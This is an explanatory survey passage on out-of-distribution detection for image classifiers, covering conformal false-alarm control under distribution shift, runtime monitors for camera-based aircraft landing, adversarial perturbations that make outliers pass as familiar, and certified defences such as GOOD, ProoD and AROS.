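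The false discovery rate is also only an average, so the proportion of false alarms in a particular batch can be much higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds that proportion.

### When ordinary inputs change

Conformal guarantees fail when familiar inputs no longer resemble the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes and the rest show night scenes, and a threshold flags 3% of the daytime photographs and 23% of the night ones. The overall false-alarm rate is 5%. If half of the later photographs show night scenes, the false-alarm rate rises to 13%, although every object in them is familiar.

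If the change affects only how often each kind of input appears, reweighting the calibration set can correct for it. *ConfHit* (2026) gives a formula from Jin and Candès in which $w(x)$ is how common an input is now, relative to how common it was at calibration:

$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S(x_i)\le S(x)\}}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

In the example, each night photograph gets a weight of 5 and each daytime photograph a weight of 0.56. The user has to know or estimate these weights. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) shows that weighting can restore control of the false discovery rate, but also notes that it cannot help with inputs outside the range of the calibration data. If the calibration set has no photographs of snow, weighting cannot show how snow scenes should score.

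A system can use the same ranks to look for drift. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) ranks each new observation among all observations so far. Without drift, every rank is equally likely, so a cluster of high or low ranks suggests drift. This signal weakens as more drifted observations join the comparison set.

Such a test may detect a change without revealing its cause. A run of low scores could mean that the camera has changed or that more outliers are arriving. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that unlabelled data is not enough to distinguish drift from contamination by outliers. Recalibrating automatically on recent inputs is therefore risky, because outliers among them lower the threshold and make similar outliers more likely to pass. Somebody has to label at least a sample of the new inputs.

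### Detecting unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while a system is in use, should be judged by the wrong predictions it removes. They call this aim out-of-model-scope detection. An input is outside the model's scope if the model mislabels it, whether or not the input resembles the training data. In one of their examples, a ResNet-34 correctly labelled 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 images and 80.4% after a strong increase in brightness. A detector that rejected all the brighter images would discard mostly correct answers.

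Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as familiar data. They paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new classes, three with changes such as blur, and three with images altered to fool the classifier. They tested two networks, for a total of 54 settings. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which accepted every familiar image and rejected every unfamiliar one. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, this detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most settings. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred or otherwise altered, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

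These tests contain far more outliers than most real systems would receive, so the problem can be worse in practice. Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate on familiar inputs, and 1,000 out of a million inputs belong to new classes. It makes 19,980 errors on familiar inputs and 1,000 on the new classes. A perfect OOD detector would remove only the 1,000 errors on new classes, or 4.8% of all errors.

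Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the top probability, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. The results depended on whether the aim was to catch errors or outliers. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall within the range of the training features, was clearly the most cautious monitor only when the aim was to catch errors. They set the adjustable thresholds to give the best balance of errors caught and correct predictions kept, but a user would need labels to find those thresholds.

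Removing misclassified training images before fitting Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were right stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but the step adds almost no work. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose thresholds, using the same definition of a good monitor.

This is a strong case for measuring errors whenever the purpose is to prevent them, but OOD detection is still useful. A classifier is wrong about every input from a new class, and its accuracy on familiar test data doesn't show how often such inputs will appear. Mistakes on familiar classes and inputs from new classes also need different responses. A second look may settle an ambiguous photograph of a dog, but if photographs of foxes keep appearing, the classifier probably needs a new class. Detecting new classes and preventing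 errors can also conflict, as the ImageNet-OOD experiments showed, so an evaluation should report both the share of new-class inputs caught and the share of wrong predictions removed.

### After an alarm in an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats OOD detection as one of several kinds of monitoring for camera-based landing systems. Following Guérin and colleagues, it describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes between monitoring a network's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation.

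The paper proposes a monitor that checks whether the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that the network's estimate depends on. If they are absent, the system should discard the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high.

The aircraft then has to manage without that estimate, for example by relying on other instruments or the pilot. Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second during a one-minute approach. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean discarding 90 of the 1,800 estimates. Single gaps might not matter, but false alarms are likely to come in runs because consecutive images look alike. A guarantee about the average false-alarm rate does not limit how long the aircraft could be without an estimate.

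### Inputs altered to pass as familiar

An attacker can alter an unfamiliar image slightly so that a detector accepts it as familiar. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows both the network and the detector. They also limit the change to each pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the scale, which leaves the object recognisable to a person.

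Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives mean AUROC over six outlier datasets when the attack makes outliers look familiar. The fDBD score measures how close an input's features are to the boundaries between classes.

| Score | Changes up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 |
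|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| Energy | 55.2% | 22.9% | 3.2% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

When the changes are largest, an altered outlier almost always scores higher than a real familiar image, whether the score is the top probability or energy. The researchers also altered familiar images to lower their scores, which reduced the AUROC of the top probability to 27.9%. An attacker could use such false alarms to overload the people who review them.

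ROSS, the defence in the last row, scores 25 noisy copies of an image and takes the median. If the median is high enough, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the copies' scores vary less. ROSS needs no retraining, but the detector using it still accepted 82.0% of the most strongly altered outliers at the usual threshold. The attack in the main comparison targeted the original score, so an attacker who targeted the ROSS score might do better.

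### Training on worst-case outliers

Outlier exposure lowers a classifier's confidence on example outliers, but not on slightly altered versions of them. Adversarial training for OOD detection finds the change, within a set limit, that most raises the classifier's confidence on an outlier, then trains the classifier to give the altered image low confidence. ACET, introduced in the paper that proved the ReLU overconfidence theorem, works this way. ATOM does too, and it also searches a large collection for the most informative outliers to train on.

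The protection from both methods is uncertain because a failed attack does not prove that a better one would also fail. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, found the methods much less robust than earlier tests had suggested. They also found that repeated training could give inconsistent results, sometimes with almost no protection. These weaknesses are the main argument for proving a limit on the classifier's confidence.

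### Proving a limit on confidence

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced GOOD, which uses interval bound propagation. For each pixel, the method takes the whole range of values that the attacker can reach, rather than a single value, and follows it through the network. If a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a limit on how far any logit can exceed another.

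Limiting the gaps between a classifier's logits also limits its confidence. If no logit in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or 23%. GOOD trains the network to keep these limits low around example outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the researchers proved that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01 could not raise a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence above 22.7%. The proof applies only to small changes to that photograph, so the classifier could still be confident about other unfamiliar objects.

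The allowed changes were 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The guaranteed AUROC is calculated as if every outlier reached its proven confidence limit, so no allowed attack can reduce the true AUROC below it. GOOD worked very well for the house-number classifier, which had an accuracy of 96.3% and a guaranteed AUROC of 97.3% with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the version with the best trade-off guaranteed only 42.3% on the same outliers. Its accuracy of 90.1% matched that of ordinary training on the same network, but the method needs fairly shallow networks, which are less accurate than a ResNet.

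ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids this loss by leaving classification to an ordinary network. A separate small network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that the input is familiar, and the two combine as

$$p(y|x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y|x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

If interval bounds show that $q$ cannot exceed 0.2 near an outlier, then with ten classes the final confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28%, however confident the ordinary classifier is. The design also makes confidence fall towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU networks are overconfident.

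The table compares classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers and changes of up to 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained the earlier methods for this comparison.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
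| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD has practically the same accuracy as ordinary training. Its results under attack are almost the same as its guaranteed results, so a stronger attack could do little more damage. But 53.3% is close to chance, and Meinke and colleagues add that no method, including ProoD, gives a useful bound on the false-positive rate under attack. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that nearly every altered outlier passes as in-distribution at the usual threshold.

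The guarantee also depends on how rare outliers are. ProoD trains its small network as if familiar inputs and outliers were equally common, then adds a constant $\Delta$ to the network's logit to correct for this. The CIFAR-10 version uses $\Delta = 3$, which corresponds to about one outlier in 21 inputs. One in 1,000 would require $\Delta = 6.9$, which makes the network more likely to accept an input and so weakens the guarantee. With $\Delta = 5$ on CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC for house numbers was only 19.7%. On larger ImageNet photographs of animals, it was between 57.5% and 67.4% for flowers, aircraft and cars.

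### Later defences

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, placed a denoising diffusion model before ProoD's main classifier. On CIFAR-10, this raised the mean AUROC under attack from 64.2% to 83.2% and left the guarantee almost unchanged, at 59.5%. They also derived a bound for any classifier by averaging the classifier's predictions over noisy copies of an input. The bound applies only when the averaged top probability exceeds 50%, and its formula gives values above 100% once that probability passes about 66%, so it constrains few inputs. Computing the bound took 10,000 noisy copies per image.

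*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) judged that methods with provable guarantees could not compete with adversarial training at pixel changes of up to 8/255. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) reached an AUROC of 80.1% under attacks of that size, compared with a previous best of 37.8%, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Their method, AROS, generates artificial outliers as feature vectors and trains the network so that small disturbances to the features die away. Its stability theorem does not bound how much the score can move for a given pixel change, so the 80.1% has been shown only for the attacks they tried.

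*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) lists robustness to attack among the directions for future work. Some methods for a related task, detecting altered inputs whether or not the original was familiar, offer guarantees about their decisions. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) proves that its detector rejects every successful attack within a set size, but the detector also rejects some unaltered inputs. An earlier method guarantees that every input it flags has been altered, but it misses some attacks. As with an ordinary threshold, the better choice depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm.
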